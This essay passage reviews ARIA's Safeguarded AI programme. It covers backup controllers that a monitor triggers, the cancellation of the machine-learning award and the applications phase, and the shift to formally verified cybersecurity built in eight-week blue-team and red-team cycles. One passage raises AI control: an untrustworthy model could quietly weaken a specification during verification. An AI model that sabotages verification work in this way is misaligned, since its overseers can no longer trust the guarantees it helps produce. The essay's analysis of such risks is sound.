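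In a bioreactor, a tank in which living cells make a drug, the main controller might be a neural network that adjusts the feed and oxygen to maximize yield. The backup could be a simple rule that keeps the cells alive but produces less. Engineers would need to prove that the rule can rescue the batch from any state in which the monitor might trigger it. They would need to prove little about the network, which makes the task far easier, but they would need a model of the cells that stays accurate near the limits of what they can survive.

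The same arrangement is harder for a car because other road users keep moving while the backup takes over.

### Two cancellations

ARIA offered one organisation an £18 million grant for the programme's machine-learning track, with applications due by October 1, 2025. The winner had to be a non-profit, and ARIA wanted it to set new standards for governance and security as well as do the research. Up to five teams had already received money to spend three and a half months on proposals.

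Dalrymple stopped the competition before choosing a winner. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, he explains that he had told colleagues he would more likely than not select nobody. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected, and he now thought many of the skills the programme needed would soon come "by default". A dedicated team seemed much less valuable than when the programme began. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and its chief executive agreed.

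The £18 million went to tooling. Dalrymple also saw a new use for the tools, because AI companies want hard tasks for training their next models. ARIA could release its toolkit with examples such as a verified firewall, and the companies could train models to produce proofs that a trusted kernel accepts. Better models would make the toolkit more useful. The argument is persuasive, but it also means a safety programme would help make frontier models more capable in general.

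ARIA made its second cancellation in 2026, when it dropped the planned second phase of the applications track and shifted the track towards cybersecurity. It let existing projects finish and considered extending a few of the best. According to Ammann's programme page, ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than a general chatbot. That made most sense if developers might keep the most dangerous models off the open market, a hypothesis ARIA now considers false.

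In the thesis, Ammann adds that timely international consensus on using gatekeepers has "become less likely". The programme has therefore dropped its aim of changing how the world deploys AI, at least for now, and instead seeks to make society more resilient to the AI systems people deploy anyway.

### Progress or retreat

In hindsight, dropping the machine-learning award looks like the right decision. By August 2026, general-purpose AI agents had produced lean-zip and a commercial prover had finished PutnamBench. A new non-profit with £18 million would have spent much of 2026 hiring, and would probably have built on models from the big AI companies anyway.

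Those successes are all in mathematics and software. Dalrymple's argument is much weaker for world models, because no kernel can check them against reality. ARIA's teams would have had to face that problem in the applications track, with real data and industrial partners.

Cancelling the second phase was therefore a retreat from the position paper's central claim, that an AI system acting in the physical world can have a quantitative guarantee. A world model is easier to build for software, because people designed processors and programming languages and can in principle describe them exactly. Success in cybersecurity would be very welcome, but it would show that AI makes an established technique cheaper, and HACMS and seL4 had already shown that the technique works.

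The best argument for ARIA's focus on information technology is that it gives faster feedback than factories or hospitals. Speed is important because Dalrymple now expects AI to change society sooner than he once did. A demonstrator that works in 2029 would come after the programme's end and perhaps too late to matter. Any future gatekeeper would also need verified software, because an attacker who controls the computer can ignore the gatekeeper's decisions.

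The thesis still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets, and raises the possibility of another call for applications in 2027. But the programme ends that year, so such a call would leave very little time for a project as slow as SAILS. The change seems to be progress on tools but a retreat on demonstrators, and the retreat matters more for judging whether the 2024 framework works as a whole.

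The change also makes the programme more dependent on models it doesn't control. Ammann says AI agents can speed up verification without anyone having to trust them blindly, but acknowledges that their usefulness still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. An untrustworthy model could still weaken a specification, and ARIA no longer plans to fund a separate organisation with strong security to do the machine-learning work.

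### Cybersecurity in eight-week sprints

On May 20, 2026, Ammann published a £20 million cybersecurity call for three to six "blue teams" to build and verify security-critical software, and an independent "red team" to attack it. Suggested targets include the outer defences of critical infrastructure networks, the software that runs AI models, and proof checkers.

AI has made this work urgent. The call cites 22 vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.6 found in Firefox over two weeks, and a 27-year-old bug that Claude Mythos Preview found in the OpenBSD operating system. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) argues that finding and patching bugs one at a time favours attackers even when both sides have the same AI tools. Defenders have to test each patch and install it without interrupting, for example, a power station, while attackers can use the bug at once. A proof can rule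 out a whole class of bugs in advance.

She argues more broadly that defenders should have the advantage in "pure cyber", her term for attacks that work only by sending data to a machine. A program can respond to data in a limited number of ways, at least in principle. If a proof shows that every response is acceptable, an attacker has no flaw to exploit this way. The definition excludes attacks that rely on tricking an employee, physical side channels, badly configured systems or tampering with a supplier, all of which are common in practice. By the estimates in the call, pure cyber accounts for 30% to 40% of the total cost of attacks.

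ARIA uses this share to value a robust defence at a trillion pounds a year or more worldwide. The call cites £5 trillion for 2020, and 30% to 40% of that would be £1.5 trillion to £2 trillion. But such estimates assume that verified software replaces nearly all the software now in use, and that attackers who can no longer send malicious data don't switch to tricking employees. They therefore indicate the size of the problem more than the savings to expect from eight projects.

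A proof about source code also does not cover the layers below it, as the runtime flaw behind lean-zip showed. The call therefore encourages teams to extend proofs down from the source code to the compiled program, the processor's instructions and eventually the circuits. Each step leaves users with less to take on trust. But manufacturers usually define a processor's instructions in hundreds of pages of prose, and two chips may implement an ambiguous sentence differently. Somebody has to formalize the manual before anyone can prove that a program runs correctly on the chip.

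Each cycle lasts eight weeks. A blue team spends six weeks building and verifying a component against a stated specification and threat model. The red team then has one week to break it, and reports every attempt with a reproducible copy of any attack that worked. In the last week, the blue team studies the report and agrees its next target with ARIA. A project running from September 1, 2026 to the end of November 2027 would have time for eight cycles. Computing, at up to £200,000 per cycle, could come to £1.6 million, about half of a typical award.

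Short cycles suit a field where the tools improve every few months, because a team can choose a harder target whenever a new model makes one feasible. They may suit large systems less well. The changes to seL4 that took the most work were those that made old invariants false throughout the kernel, and a team with six weeks has good reason to avoid such targets. Teams can build each component on the previous one, which would help if they are willing to spend a whole cycle on repairs.

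One week is also a short time for an attack. The HACMS red team had six weeks with the rebuilt quadcopter, while ARIA's red team has to test every blue team's system in each cycle. But ARIA's team can watch the work from the start and use AI agents that didn't exist in 2017. The agent that attacked lean-zip found both faults within a day or so. A successful attack will show whether the fault was in unproved code, a false assumption or a weak specification. If no attack succeeds, that will be ordinary test evidence, and fairly weak after a single week.

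ARIA has since gone beyond its original plan. Ammann's programme page lists eight projects sharing £22 million, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The containment work keeps part of the original gatekeeper idea, but putting a barrier around an agent doesn't establish whether a permitted message to a power station would cause a blackout. The original plan was meant to answer questions of that kind.

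On September 4, 2026, ARIA opened a rolling call for further blue teams, with a first cut-off on October 31 and decisions due on November 30. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists the same funding as the original call, £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team.

The announced awards are commitments to do research, so they don't yet add to the evidence at any grade. The projects could produce real-artefact results quickly, because ARIA wants production-grade components rather than exercises. Operational use will take longer. ARIA is introducing teams to infrastructure operators and may give extra money to teams that are ready to deploy. But the projects finish only a month before the programme does, so ARIA's funding will have ended before it is clear whether an operator relies on a verified component through a winter or two.

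### Other sources of money

Most other funding in this area supports either general AI safety or mathematics and software. The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, is in the first group. It has £27 million for about 60 projects, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, and its backers include ARIA, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. The average is about £450,000 per project, a sixth of what ARIA gives each cybersecurity project. Grants of this size are enough to test many research ideas but not to build and maintain a large verified system.

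The AI for Math Fund and DARPA's expMath programme support the use of AI in mathematics, which should mainly help with finding proofs and translating statements. The Beneficial AI Foundation's work on the cryptography library that Signal uses, and its part in Signal Shot, are closer to ARIA's new direction. None of this work replaces the physical demonstrators that ARIA gave up when it cancelled the second phase.
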